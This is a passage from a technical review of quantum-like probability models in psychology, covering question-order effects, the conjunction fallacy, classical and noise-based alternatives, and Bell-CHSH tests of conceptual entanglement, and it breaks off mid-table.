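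Boyer-Kassem and colleagues warn against adding dimensions just because the simple model has failed. When physicists find that several states share one measured value, they usually trace this to a symmetry, and they can separate the states by breaking that symmetry, for example with a magnetic field. A psychologist should likewise be able to say what the extra dimensions stand for. Pothos and Busemeyer suggest that single lines correspond to the most elementary emotions, and that a broader emotion such as happiness covers many of them. If so, there should be more specific questions with one line for each answer, and reciprocity would apply to those questions. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues concede that such questions may be hard to find.

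### Asking about Linda in both orders

The usual experiments on Linda can't test reciprocity, because participants rate statements instead of answering two questions in a row. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, therefore gave French students the description of Linda and asked whether she was a bank teller and whether she was a feminist, in one order or the other. They did the same with three other stories that produce the conjunction fallacy. They ran seven tasks in all, each with 302 to 496 participants, and the results of all seven violated the Grand Reciprocity equations.

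In one of the two Linda tasks, 7 of the 13 students who first said Linda was a bank teller then said she was a feminist. Of the 62 who first said she was a feminist, only 5 then said she was a bank teller. These figures rule out the two-dimensional model for this task if the angle is the same for every student.

Another comparison in the same data is harder for the model's defenders to answer. The model explains the fallacy by making "feminist, then bank teller" more probable than "bank teller" alone. But 8% of the students who heard the bank teller question first said yes to it, while only 3% of those who heard the feminist question first said yes to both. Defenders could reply that rating a statement differs from answering a question. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues anticipate this reply and point out that their experiment takes participants through the steps that the model attributes to them.

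They also reject the versions with more dimensions in three of the seven tasks. The strongest case is the same Linda task, which violates the QQ equality. In one order, 45% of the students gave the same answer to both questions, compared with 65% in the other order. Differences between people can't explain this.

The other two rejections are weaker. One concerns a story about a Russian woman who may live in New York and may be an interpreter, and the other a man who may have had a heart attack and may be over 55. In both, the share of yes answers to each question changed by less than 10 percentage points when the questions were reversed, which Boyer-Kassem and colleagues count as no order effect. In the model, the fallacy can't be larger than the rise in yes answers to the less likely question when it comes second, so a change of less than 10 points rules out a large fallacy but not a small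 one.

### Repeating an answer after another question

If an interviewer asks about Clinton, then about Gore, and then about Clinton again, most people would presumably repeat their first answer about Clinton. Response replicability means that people repeat their answer both when a question is asked again immediately and when another question comes in between. Projective measurement guarantees only the immediate repetition. In the example with the secure job, "secure" and "happy" are 30° apart, so a woman who says that her job is secure and then that she is happy would have a 1/4 probability of saying that her job is not secure if asked about it again.

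In 2014 Khrennikov, Basieva, Dzhafarov and Busemeyer showed that this problem is general. If projective measurements represent two questions and people always repeat their answers, the questions can't produce order effects. Tull and Ozawa give a short proof. Let P be the projector for an answer to A, and Q the projector for an answer to B. The probability of giving the two answers in that order is ‖QPψ‖², and the probability of then repeating the first is ‖PQPψ‖². If people always repeat it, the two are equal. By Pythagoras's theorem,

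‖QPψ‖² = ‖PQPψ‖² + ‖(I − P)QPψ‖²,

so the last term must be zero. If this is true for every state vector ψ, then (I − P)QP = 0, which means that

QP = PQP.

Because P and Q are projectors, we can reverse the order of the factors on both sides. The left-hand side becomes PQ and the right-hand side stays the same, so QP = PQ and the questions are compatible.

The proof holds in any number of dimensions, so using planes or larger subspaces doesn't avoid this result. Allowing for differences between people doesn't avoid it either. If everyone in a survey always repeats their answers, the theorem rules out order effects for each person, and therefore for the pooled data.

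There is little evidence for response replicability, however. Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa (2025), in *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, know of only one experiment on it. The experimenters concluded that people do not always repeat their answers, but others disputed that interpretation. Fuyama and colleagues' main argument for replicability is that people with a working short-term memory can repeat what they have just said. This is plausible for an opinion poll, but less so for a long series of quick ratings. A person might also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it, even though her opinion has changed. The third question would then partly measure her memory, and a model would have to include memory.

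### Measurements with noise

Physicists also use generalised measurements, in which the operator M for an answer need not be a projector. The operators for all the answers to a question must still add up to the identity, and none may give a negative probability. The probability of the answer is ⟨ψ, Mψ⟩. For example, if S is the projector for "secure", the operator

M = 0.9S + 0.1(I − S)

describes someone who reports the wrong answer one time in ten.

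The usual rule for the new state multiplies the state vector by the square root of M and rescales the result to length 1. The probability of giving the same answer twice in a row is then ⟨ψ, M²ψ⟩. For someone who always repeats her answer, this must equal ⟨ψ, Mψ⟩, the probability of giving it once. If the two are equal for every state, then M² = M, so M is a projector and the theorem applies again. In the example, a person whose state vector lies on "secure" says so with probability 0.9 and, having said so, repeats it with probability only 0.9.

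Tull and Ozawa prove that, for the usual generalised measurements, if people in a particular state always repeat their answers, there are no order effects in that state. A modeller who uses these measurements therefore cannot avoid the theorem by assuming that the troublesome states never occur.

### Instruments

Ozawa and Khrennikov's solution is to separate the probability of an answer from its effect on the person. They use quantum instruments, which assign to each answer x a map I that turns the density matrix ρ into a new matrix I(ρ). The trace of the new matrix is the probability of the answer, and dividing the matrix by its trace gives the person's state after answering. For a projective measurement, I(ρ) = PρP. Other instruments give every answer the same probability as a projective measurement does but leave the person in a different state. In *Open Systems, Quantum Probability,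 and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling*, Khrennikov (2023) calls the projection rule the simplest kind of update and says it can't cover all cognitive phenomena.

Fuyama and colleagues note that in a finite-dimensional space, no instrument can make noisy answers perfectly repeatable. Ozawa and Khrennikov therefore keep the projectors for the probabilities and change only the update. Their model is the one with three types of people, one of which changes the second opinion to match the first answer. Suppose that a woman of this type trusts Gore but not Clinton:

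- If the interviewer asks about Clinton, Gore and Clinton again, she says no to Clinton, which changes her opinion of Gore to no. She says no to Gore, and this already matches her opinion of Clinton, so she says no to Clinton again.
- If the interviewer asks about Gore, Clinton and Gore again, she says yes all three times by the same steps.

A respondent's answers depend on the order of the questions, yet she always repeats her first answer when the first question is asked again. This is true even of people who avoid giving the same answer to both questions, because their opinion on the second question already differs from their first answer when the first question returns. According to Tull and Ozawa, the model fits the Clinton and Gore poll with an error of 0.75%.

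The fit is a weak test of the model. The starting state assigns a probability to each of twelve combinations of two opinions and a type, which leaves eleven free parameters, and the poll provides only six independent numbers. The model's real predictions are the QQ equality and response replicability, which hold for any starting state.

Instruments in general do not imply even these. A modeller could choose an instrument for question A that preserves the answer just given but sets the chance of a yes to question B to any value, with one value after a yes to A and another after a no. With a similar instrument for B, people asked the same question twice in a row would always repeat their answer, and the model could match any results for the two question orders. Fuyama and colleagues acknowledge that instruments of the kind they recommend can either satisfy or violate the QQ equality. They regard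 this as useful because data on how people judge literature violate the equality, and projective measurements can't describe those data. But a theory that can accommodate both outcomes gains no support from the surveys in which the equality holds, unless it also explains why people use the instruments that satisfy it.

In *On the Foundations of the Brussels Operational-Realistic Approach to Cognition*, Aerts, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sozzo (2018) keep the idea that an answer changes a state but question the Born rule. They no longer assume that the elastic band in their model is equally likely to break at any point. This too allows more patterns of answers than the standard model does.

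Ozawa and Khrennikov's solution also changes what an order effect implies about the mind. In earlier models the effect arises because the two questions are incompatible, whereas in theirs the questions are compatible and only the changes of state fail to commute. Fuyama and colleagues write that at each moment the person has a consistent set of probabilities for the answers to both questions, and that one might say the model "recovers mental realism". Everyone in the model has definite opinions from the start, so the question does not create a person's first answer, although answering can change her state.

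## Whether classical models can fit the same data

*Modeling Combination of Question Order Effect, Response Replicability Effect, and QQ-Equality* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2020) presents a model in which people with definite opinions can produce order effects, so psychologists may not need quantum probability to explain such effects.

Tull and Ozawa proved that a classical model can always fit the data for answers given in sequence. Whether it can fit as well as a quantum-like model with as few assumptions is a separate question, which no proof can settle.

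### Why Bayesian models fail

A classical model in Tull and Ozawa's sense has a finite list of possible states of mind. For each state, it gives the probability of every combination of an answer and a next state. In a Bayesian model, the next state is always the same as the current one, although the answer can still be random.

Suppose a share ρ(s) of people are in state s, and they say yes to A with probability a(s) and to B with probability b(s). The probability of yes to A and then yes to B is the sum of ρ(s)a(s)b(s) over all states. For the opposite order it is the sum of ρ(s)b(s)a(s), which is the same number, so there can be no order effects.

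The law of total probability also holds. Adding the two routes to "yes to B", through yes and through no to A, gives the sum of

ρ(s)[a(s) + 1 − a(s)]b(s) = ρ(s)b(s),

which is the probability of yes to B when nobody asks A. A Bayesian model therefore can't explain why people who first categorised a face attacked less often. Adding more states or making the answers noisier would not help.

The calculation fails if answering can change s, and a small change is enough to produce an order effect. In one of Tull and Ozawa's examples, a person is in one of two states, "yes" or "no". When asked question A, she reports her state. When asked question B, she reports her state and then switches to the other one. If she starts in "yes" and A comes first, she answers yes to both questions. If B comes first, she answers yes and then no. Nothing in this model is random, and she is always in a definite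 state.

### A classical model for any sequence of answers

Tull and Ozawa's theorem requires only that later questions do not affect earlier answers. If a pollster asks some people about Clinton and then Gore, and asks others about Clinton twice, the share who say yes to the first question must be the same in both groups. Random assignment ensures this, apart from sampling error, unless people know in advance which questions are coming. Quantum-like models of sequential answers have to meet the same requirement.

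In the classical model, a person's state is a record of the questions she has heard and the answers she has given. Everyone starts with a blank record. For each new question, the modeller sets the probability of each answer to the share of people in the data with the same record who gave that answer. Multiplying these probabilities along a sequence of answers gives the observed share of people who gave that sequence.

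For two yes-no questions asked in both orders, three states are enough: a blank state, and two that record only whether the last answer was yes or no. For the Clinton and Gore poll, the probabilities of saying yes are:

| Question | From blank | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Gore | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.38 |

Someone who is asked about Clinton first says yes to both questions with probability 0.53 × 0.92, or 0.49. For someone who is asked about Gore first, the probability is 0.76 × 0.74, or 0.56. Both figures match the shares in the poll, as do those for the other combinations of answers.

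The model fits perfectly because the six probabilities in the table come from the poll's six independent numbers. It would fit just as well if the order effects had gone the other way or the QQ equality had failed. Tull and Ozawa acknowledge that these models essentially encode the data. They would regard a quantum-like model that explained a large data set with very few parameters as compelling evidence, even if classical models of the same data existed.

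The three-state model is also an odd description of people, because it records the last answer but not which question was asked. If the pollster asked about Clinton twice in a row, 26% of those who had just said yes would say no. Tull and Ozawa show how to build larger models in which people always repeat their answers. The number of states also grows quickly with the length of the interview. In their construction, alternating between two yes-no questions for n questions in total takes 2ⁿ − 1 states, which is 7 for three questions and 1,023 for ten.

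The theorem doesn't contradict Pothos and Busemeyer's proof that their Markov model can't produce the disjunction effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That proof assumes that a player who has not heard her opponent's move already expects either cooperation or defection. She could instead be in a third, blank state, where her probability of cooperating need not lie between those for the other two states.

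The blank state also means that a person can have no opinion without being in a superposition. In the three-state model, nobody has a view about Clinton or Gore before the first question, yet everyone is in a definite state.

### Definite opinions and a rule for adjusting them

Ozawa and Khrennikov's model of the same poll makes the opposite assumption, that everyone already has an opinion about both men. A person's type and these two opinions determine all her answers, so the only randomness is in which people the pollster reaches.

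Many distributions of opinions and types fit the poll. One of the simplest has six groups:

| Share of people (%) | Opinions | Effect of the first answer on the other opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0 | trusts both | none |
| 2.4 | trusts only Clinton | none |
| 17.7 | trusts only Gore | none |
| 21.4 | trusts neither | none |
| 7.4 | trusts only Gore | makes it match |
| 2.1 | trusts both | makes it the opposite |

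The fifth group says no twice when Clinton comes first and yes twice when Gore does. People in the last group say yes about whichever man comes first and no about the other. So 49.0% should say yes to both questions when Clinton comes first, and 56.4% (49.0 + 7.4) when Gore does. The poll's figures were 48.99% and 56.25%. All eight predicted percentages are within 0.2 points of the observed ones.

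If no respondents adjusted their opinions, this would be a Bayesian model with no order effect. The model can fit the data with fewer than one in ten respondents adjusting. Unlike the three-state model, it also implies the QQ equality and response replicability. Busemeyer and colleagues credit it as the first model to account for both together with order effects.

Ozawa and Khrennikov also say that their model corrects for the order effect and recovers the "genuine" distribution of opinions. For each man separately, that distribution is the share who said yes when asked about him first, since the first answer always reports the original opinion. The poll does not determine how many people trusted both. In the table it is 51%, but the predictions would be exactly the same if everyone in the fourth group, and an equal number of people in the first, were replaced by people who trust only one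 of the men and make their opinions match, half trusting Clinton and half Gore. Only about 30% would then trust both.

The quantum notation adds nothing to these predictions, because the model's instruments use only the probabilities of the twelve combinations of opinions and type, which are the diagonal entries of the density matrix. A superposition of the combinations would therefore give the same predictions as the corresponding mixture. Ozawa and Khrennikov do not compare their model with classical alternatives. They argue that quantum theory is a powerful formalism whether or not classical probability could serve the same purpose, partly because it reduces calculations to simple linear algebra.

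### Whether the comparison is fair

Most of the literature compares Bayesian models with quantum-like models that use projective measurement. In both, the modeller specifies only how probable each answer is in each state, and a standard rule determines the next state. The classical rule leaves the state unchanged, while the quantum rule projects it. So when the quantum-like model fits the data better, it may be because its answers change the state, which a classical model could also allow.

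Comparing models of this restricted kind may still be useful because, as Tull and Ozawa point out, they usually need fewer parameters than models in which the modeller chooses every change of state, and so are easier to test. But quantum-like models with this restriction cannot combine order effects with response replicability, which counts against them.

Tull and Ozawa suggest looking for a classical theory of measurement in which answers change the state according to a general rule. Such a theory would be less flexible than their theorem allows and might explain more. To exclude classical models altogether, researchers would need data from pairs of questions answered together, as in the Bell tests of physics.

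### Misreadings and noisy memories

The theorem shows that a classical model can fit ratings as well as answers. For example, a trivial one can reproduce the ratings of Linda by storing them. Psychologists have looked for classical explanations that do more than store the ratings.

One explanation for the conjunction fallacy is that participants misread the question. When "Linda is a bank teller" appears next to "Linda is a feminist and a bank teller", they may take the first statement to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. It would then not be a mistake to rate the second statement as more likely. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, review experiments that ruled out this reading, for instance by also asking about "a bank teller and not a feminist". In most of them, some participants still committed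 the fallacy. Participants also committed it in a study by Tentori and colleagues, where they judged whether a Scandinavian was more likely to have blond hair, or blond hair and blue eyes.

The probability theory plus noise model, the memory-sampling model that Costello and Watts later extended to surveys, accepts that people make mistakes but keeps classical probability underneath. If a person misreads each remembered case with probability d, she counts it as a case of A when A is true and she reads it correctly, or when A is false and she misreads it. Her average estimate is therefore

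(1 − d)P(A) + d(1 − P(A)) = (1 − 2d)P(A) + d.

This moves estimates towards one half. If d is 0.1, an event with probability 0.05 gets an average estimate of 0.14, and one with probability 0.95 gets 0.86.

Conjunctions are more complicated, so the model gives them a slightly higher error rate. Suppose that a person's memories make "bank teller" 0.05 probable and "feminist and bank teller" 0.04. If the error rate for the conjunction is 0.15, its average estimate is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.15, or about 0.18, compared with 0.14 for "bank teller". The fallacy appears even though the underlying probabilities obey the classical rules. Even when the conjunction has the lower average, some people will rate it higher by chance.

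The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2020, leads to the same average estimates without any misreading. Someone who recalls N cases and finds that A is true in S of them does not report S/N. She treats her sample as small and reports

(S + β)/(N + 2β),

as if she had also seen β cases with A and β without it. With N = 8 and β = 1, the average estimate is 0.8P(A) + 0.1, exactly as in the noise model with d = 0.1. Conjunctions move further towards one half because people are assumed to recall fewer cases for them. The two models differ in how they explain the bias, which is a fault of memory in one and a reasonable correction in the other. They also differ in the range of individual estimates. With these values, nobody using the Bayesian Sampler would report less than 0.1, whereas a person with noisy memory could report zero.

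### Testing noise against interference

Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, compare the noise model with the quantum-like model of Linda that Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues published in 2011. Their most direct test divides "A or B" into three mutually exclusive cases: A with B, A without B, and B without A. In classical probability, the probabilities of these cases add up to that of "A or B". The same is true in the 2011 model, as long as people always consider A and B in the same order.

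Under the noise model, the three separate estimates should add up to 2d more than the estimate for "A or B", where d is the single error rate. Each estimate contains an extra d, so the three together contain 3d, while the estimate for "A or B" contains only one d.

In one experiment, 66 participants estimated the probability of nine pairs of weather events in Ireland, along with their combinations. The sum was too large for every pair, by 0.38 for icy and windy days up to 0.67 for rainy and windy days. Differences between participants can't reconcile the 2011 model with this result, because if the sum is right for each person, it is also right on average.

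The model might still fit the data, however, because it has a rule that people start with the likelier event. Someone might then start with "rainy" when judging "rainy and windy" but with "not windy" when judging "rainy and not windy". Costello and Watts (2016), in *A test of two models of probability judgment*, leave this rule aside because they consider it circular. A person has to judge both probabilities to know which is larger, but if the events are incompatible, her judgements may depend on which she makes first. This is a reasonable objection to the rule, but the weather data do not test it.

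A third experiment avoids the problem by using pairs in which the first event causes the second, such as a rise in cigarette tax and a fall in smoking, so the cause always comes first in the 2011 model. Only nineteen students judged five such pairs, but the sums were far too large, by 0.59 to 0.81.

The same experiment tested the conjunction fallacy. If people consider the cause first, then under the 2011 model they can rate the conjunction above the cause only through random error. Participants rated the conjunction above the cause in 34% of cases and above the effect in 30%. In the most extreme case, 89% thought Dublin Bus was more likely to keep its prices down and gain passengers than to keep its prices down.

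In a fourth experiment, 85 participants (after exclusions) ranked statements about people in six stories. One story was about a taxi driver who had lost his job and might be under high stress. A quarter of the participants ranked "laid off and stressed" above "laid off", and 14% ranked it above "stressed". Across all six stories, participants ranked the combined statement above the cause alone 18% of the time and above the effect alone 13% of the time. When Costello and colleagues counted only participants who considered the first event a strong cause of the second, both rates were 17%. These rates are much lower than those for Linda, so random error could explain more of them.

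The weakest evidence comes from the first experiment, in which 83 students judged twelve pairs of weather events. Between 37% and 66% committed the fallacy, depending on the pair. Costello and colleagues argue that these events are compatible, since people in Ireland have seen many days that are both cloudy and cold, and that the 2011 model therefore predicts few fallacies. To check whether the events are compatible, they compared the conjunction estimates of students who thought A likelier with those of students who thought B likelier. Only one pair showed a significant difference, and that pair had the lowest rate of fallacies. But the two groups contained different people with different beliefs about the weather, so order could have affected some students' estimates even where the group averages were similar.

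### Noise in a quantum-like model

The experiments refute the 2011 model as a complete account of how people rate probabilities. They do not show that the underlying probabilities are classical, because a quantum-like model can include noise too.

Two smaller sums show how. The first adds the estimates for A and "B without A" and subtracts the estimate for "A or B". The second adds the estimates for "A with B" and "A without B" and subtracts the estimate for A. Classical probability requires both sums to be zero. In the 2011 model, any interference term for A appears in both sums with opposite signs, so if one sum is positive, the other must be negative. In the weather experiment, both sums were positive for every pair.

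Costello and colleagues doubt that an extended quantum-like model could produce this. But if people misread memories in the way the noise model describes, and the probabilities underneath are quantum-like, the sums become

d + (1 − 2d)δ and d − (1 − 2d)δ,

where δ is the interference term. Both are positive as long as the noise outweighs the interference.

The noise model also has difficulties. With a single error rate it predicts that the two sums will be equal, but for cloudy and rainy days they were 0.13 and 0.43. The higher error rate for conjunctions makes the fit worse, because it should make the first sum larger than the second for an event that people consider likely, and participants in the other weather experiment gave "cloudy" an average of 0.75. Interference could account for the gap, but the fixed order in the 2011 model allows it for only one of the two events, and the corresponding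 sums for "rainy" also differed, at 0.35 and 0.20.

The size of the errors is another difficulty for the noise model. The smaller sums averaged about 0.25, which would mean that people misread a quarter of their memories, whereas earlier fits of the model found error rates of around 0.1. Costello and colleagues reply that a few very large values raise the average, and that the most common value is 0.1. But the model's formula predicts averages, so it has to explain the 0.25.

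They also simulated 10,000 participants for each of the 21 weather pairs, all with consistent classical probabilities and noisy memories. The simulated rates of the conjunction fallacy differed from the real ones by about 7 points on average, so classical probabilities with noise can produce roughly the right number of fallacies. The simulation is weaker evidence about whether the classical model is economical, because it took the average and spread of the estimates for A, B and "A and B" from the data for each pair.

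### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

Huang and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2011 model, agree that it was incomplete because it described probabilities but not how people turn them into ratings. Their new model, the Quantum Sequential Sampler, combines Bayesian and quantum-like reasoning to produce a subjective probability, then uses sequential sampling to turn that probability into a rating. In models of this general kind, a person takes in small pieces of evidence one after another until she responds, so the same subjective probability can lead to different ratings.

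Huang and colleagues compared their model with the Bayesian Sampler in a new experiment, in which 1,451 participants made 78 judgements each, or more than 113,000 in total. This is a harder test than fitting three ratings of Linda, because the same underlying state has to account for all of a person's judgements. Participants who make so many judgements are also less likely to misread a statement. The researchers argue that their model is the more accurate account of probabilistic reasoning. They also found, unexpectedly, that people systematically overestimated probabilities.

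Overestimation is a problem for both classical models. They raise low estimates and lower high ones by the same rule, so the average estimates for an event and its negation still add up to 1. But the probabilities of an event and its negation also add up to 1 in a quantum-like model. If people overestimate both, the explanation has to lie in how they produce their ratings, whichever probability rules they use.

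The two models therefore differ in two ways, and a better fit would not show which difference was responsible. A more informative comparison would keep the sequential sampling process but make all the events compatible, so that the underlying probabilities were classical. If the fit then got much worse, the quantum probabilities would account for some of the original model's success.

Such a comparison must also account for the number of parameters. A complete classical distribution over k yes-no events has 2ᵏ − 1 free probabilities, which is 3 for two events and 15 for four. The Bayesian Sampler needs that distribution plus β and the sample sizes. A quantum-like model can use a smaller space for incompatible events, but it needs parameters for the angles between them.

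In 2026, researchers gave the same task to OpenAI's language model GPT-5, and its judgements matched the early quantum models better than people's did. Since GPT-5 runs on ordinary computers, this shows that a classical system can produce judgements that resemble those of a quantum-like model. The early models did not account for noise in ratings, so GPT-5 may have matched them better because its ratings were less noisy than people's. It may also have learned typical human mistakes from its training text, which probably included descriptions of the Linda experiment.

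## Entanglement, contextuality and tests that could exclude classical models

A classical model can fit any answers that people give one after another, because it can let each answer change the person's state. To exclude classical models, researchers need a situation that limits how answers can change the state. Physicists found one in the 1960s by considering two particles far apart, each measured separately. Tull and Ozawa suggest looking for a psychological counterpart in which a person judges two separate aspects of something at once, such as the sound and the picture of a video.

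In a classical model of this task, the person's state has one part for the sound and another for the picture. The two parts can be correlated in any way, but each answer depends only on the corresponding part and the question asked about it. An answer about the sound therefore can't depend on which question someone asks about the picture, and this limits how strongly the answers can agree.

### Entanglement

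A quantum-like model gives each aspect its own space and joins the two into a larger one, with an axis for each combination of answers. Suppose that the sound can be loud or quiet and the picture red or not red. If each aspect has its own state vector, with amplitudes a and b for the sound and c and d for the picture, then the joint vector is

ac·(loud, red) + ad·(loud, not red) + bc·(quiet, red) + bd·(quiet, not red).

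Physicists call this a product state. Now take the vector

ψ = (loud, red)/√2 + (quiet, not red)/√2.

For this to be a product state, ad and bc would both have to be zero, but then ac or bd would be zero too. So the state is entangled, and neither aspect has a state vector of its own.

Correlated answers alone do not show that a state is entangled. If half the participants are in the state (loud, red) and the other half in (quiet, not red), each participant's answers to these two questions also match perfectly. A state is separable if it is a product state or a mixture of product states, and every classical state of two aspects is separable. Telling an entangled state from a separable one requires more than one question about each aspect.

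### The Bell-CHSH inequality

Let A and A′ be two questions about the sound, such as whether it is loud and whether it is far away. Let B and B′ be two questions about the picture, such as whether it is red and whether it looks natural. Each participant answers one question about the sound and one about the picture. "Yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, and E(A,B) is the average product of the answers to A and B. This equals the share of people who give the same answer to both questions minus the share who give different answers.

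If a person has a definite answer to all four questions, then for her

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

When B and B′ are the same, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. When they differ, it is the other way round. The total is therefore 2 or −2 for every person, and the average over all people must lie between these values:

−2 ≤ E(A,B) + E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) − E(A′,B′) ≤ 2.

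This is the Bell-CHSH inequality. John Bell derived the first inequality of this kind in 1964, and Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt published this version in 1969. The inequality also holds if people answer partly at random, as long as each answer depends only on its own aspect and question. The minus sign can go in front of any of the four terms.

The entangled state above can violate the inequality. Suppose we measure angles from "loud" in one space and from "red" in the other, and put A at 0°, A′ at 45°, B at 22.5° and B′ at −22.5°. In this state, the probability of matching answers is the squared cosine of the angle between the two questions. Three of the pairs are 22.5° apart and match with probability 0.85. A′ and B′ are 67.5° apart and match with probability 0.15. Each term contributes about 0.71, so the sum is 2√2, or about 2.83.

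No quantum state can give a sum above 2√2, a limit called the Tsirelson bound, although arithmetic alone would allow 4. In quantum theory the answers are represented by operators whose squares are the identity, so the lengths x and y of the vectors (B + B′)ψ and (B − B′)ψ satisfy x² + y² = 4. The sum can't exceed x + y, which is largest when x and y are both √2.

### Four conditions

Tull and Ozawa set out what a cognitive experiment would have to show:

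- The task naturally consists of two judgements, each about its own aspect. Ideally, people could also make them one after the other without any order effect.
- The data satisfy no-signalling. For example, the share of people who call the sound loud is the same whether the other question is about redness or naturalness.
- The data violate the Bell-CHSH inequality.
- The sum does not exceed 2√2. A larger sum would exclude the corresponding quantum-like models as well as the classical ones.

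No-signalling matters because one question can easily influence the answer to another. A person who says yes to everything, except no to B′ when it comes with A′, has a sum of 4, the highest possible, although nothing about her is uncertain or superposed. A check for no-signalling would detect this case, because her answer to B′ depends on the question that comes with it.

Even when data of this kind satisfy no-signalling, they can't exclude classical models without the condition on separate aspects. Tull and Ozawa prove that all such data have a classical model in which people answer the two questions in sequence, the order makes no difference, and the second answer can depend on the first question. Researchers would therefore need psychological reasons to believe that judgements of the picture don't depend on the question about the sound. They can't separate two aspects of one mind as physicists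 separate particles, so far apart that no signal could pass between them in time.

### Animals and the sounds they make

The best-known claim of entanglement in cognition concerns concepts. Aerts and Sozzo introduced it in *Quantum Structure in Cognition* (2011) with the phrase "The Animal Acts", where the act is making a sound. In each of four tasks, 81 participants chose the best example of the phrase from four options, such as "the horse growls" and "the bear whinnies". Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala (2015), in *Is there contextuality in behavioral and social systems?*, give the full results, in percent:

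| | Growls | Whinnies | Snorts | Meows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 4.9 | 63.0 | 59.3 | 2.5 |
| Bear | 25.9 | 6.2 | 29.6 | 8.6 |
| Tiger | 77.8 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Cat | 8.6 | 4.9 | 9.9 | 66.7 |

Each task is a block of two rows and two columns. The sum is 2.42, which is above 2 and below 2√2, but the data strongly violate no-signalling. When the sounds were growling and whinnying, 86% chose the tiger over the cat, but only 23% did when the sounds were snorting and meowing, because tigers growl and cats meow. The task also probably does not consist of two judgements, since a participant who picks "the cat meows" from a list of four phrases makes a single choice.

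Later tests have the same problem. In *Entanglement in Cognition violating Bell Inequalities Beyond Cirel'son's Bound*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2021) review their group's results. For "The Animal eats the Food", counts of words that appear together on web pages gave a sum of 2.86. For "The Animal Acts", three large collections of text gave sums from 3.00 to 3.41. In two new tests with 81 people, the sum was close to the quantum maximum for one phrase and above it for the other. *Turing Video-based Cognitive Tests to Handle Entangled Concepts* (2024) reports another violation of the inequality for "The Animal Acts", in data that again violate no-signalling.

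The Brussels group has defended these results in several ways. Aerts (2013), in *Quantum and Concept Combination, Entangled Measurements and Prototype Theory*, argues that physicists insist on no-signalling because they fear messages that travel faster than light, and that a participant's choice raises no such worry because it is a real change of state that takes time. But signalling still matters in psychology, because the limit of 2 follows only if a person's answer to a question is the same whichever other question is asked with it.

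*Concepts and Their Dynamics* (2012) argues that disturbance in an experiment would push the sum back towards the range from −2 to 2. Random disturbance would do that, but a systematic influence can push the sum up to 4, as with the person who changes only her answer to B′.

Aerts also describes two vessels connected by a tube and holding 20 litres of clear water in total. At each vessel, someone either siphons out the water and checks whether more than 10 litres arrive, or takes a spoonful and checks that it is clear. If both people siphon, exactly one of them gets more than 10 litres. In every other combination, both checks succeed. The sum is 4, so this everyday system violates Bell's inequality, as Aerts says. But the system is classical, so it also illustrates why a violation is not evidence against classical models when no-signalling fails.

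The group's most technical defence is to use entangled measurements. Aerts and colleagues treat each task as one measurement on a four-dimensional space, rather than separate measurements of the animal and the sound. Such a model can fit sums above 2√2. Tull and Ozawa reply that a classical model can then use joint measurements too, and can draw one of the four phrases with the observed probabilities. The data can therefore be explained without entangled measurements, though there may still be good reasons to represent concepts with them. Aerts and colleagues also assign the state to the concept and not to the participant, so any entanglement they found would not be between two aspects of a person's mental state.

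### Subtracting direct influence

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala took a different approach in their theory, Contextuality-by-Default, which uses only classical probability. They accept that questions influence each other and test whether the answers depend on context in any way that this influence doesn't explain.

The theory begins by treating answers to the same question in different contexts as different variables. *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (Dzhafarov, Kujala and colleagues, 2015) points out that a single variable can't have two distributions. "Tiger or cat, with growling and whinnying" and "tiger or cat, with snorting and meowing" are therefore two variables. Given the shares of 86% and 23%, they could agree for at most 37% of people.

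The next step is to look for one joint distribution that reproduces the results of all four tasks and also makes the two versions of every question agree as often as their shares allow. If there is none, the data are contextual. For four questions in the Bell-CHSH arrangement, this happens exactly when

S − 2 − Δ > 0.

S is the largest Bell-CHSH sum, whichever term has the minus sign. To get Δ, take the change in the share choosing a given option between the two contexts, double it, and add up the results for all four questions. This calculation gives the following results for three of the published tests:

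| Test | S | Δ | S − 2 − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Animal Acts" | 2.42 | 3.78 | −3.36 |
| "Two Different Wind Directions" | 2.48 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| "Ring pen" | 2.60 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

In the wind test, participants chose two directions that together were a good example of the phrase. Aerts and colleagues say that this test, unlike their others, satisfied no-signalling. But in the data that Tull and Ozawa reprint, the share of participants choosing north-east over south-west was 38% when the other choice was between north and south, and 55% when it was between east and west. Peter Bruza's group used "ring pen" in a study of how people interpret ambiguous word pairs.

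Dzhafarov, Zhang and Kujala found no convincing case of contextuality in any of the behavioural data they reviewed. All 23 ambiguous word pairs gave negative values. Seven experiments in which a few participants adjusted one shape to match another over many trials also gave negative values, no matter how the researchers divided the adjustments into two categories.

They also examined 73 pairs of survey questions that people had answered in both orders. With only two questions, the data are contextual if the change in E(A,B) between the orders is larger than Δ. The QQ equality requires that change to be zero, so it rules out contextuality. The change slightly exceeded Δ in six of the 73 pairs, but five of these were consistent with the QQ equality, and one apparent exception is unsurprising among so many tests. The quantum-like model of question order predicts a lack of contextuality, so finding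 none in these surveys doesn't count against the model.

### The Snow Queen

The review led Dzhafarov and his colleagues to suspect that human behaviour is never contextual. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017), in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful*, then found a counterexample. They reasoned that the correlations in earlier experiments had been too weak to outweigh the direct influences, so they designed an experiment to make the correlations as strong as possible.

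They told 1,799 people online about four characters from Hans Christian Andersen's story. Two of them are beautiful, the kind Gerda and the evil Snow Queen. The other two are unattractive, a kind old Finn woman and an evil Troll. Each person saw one pair of characters and one pair of characteristics, and had to choose a character and a characteristic that matched:

| Characters | Characteristics | Matching answers (%) | Mismatched (%) |
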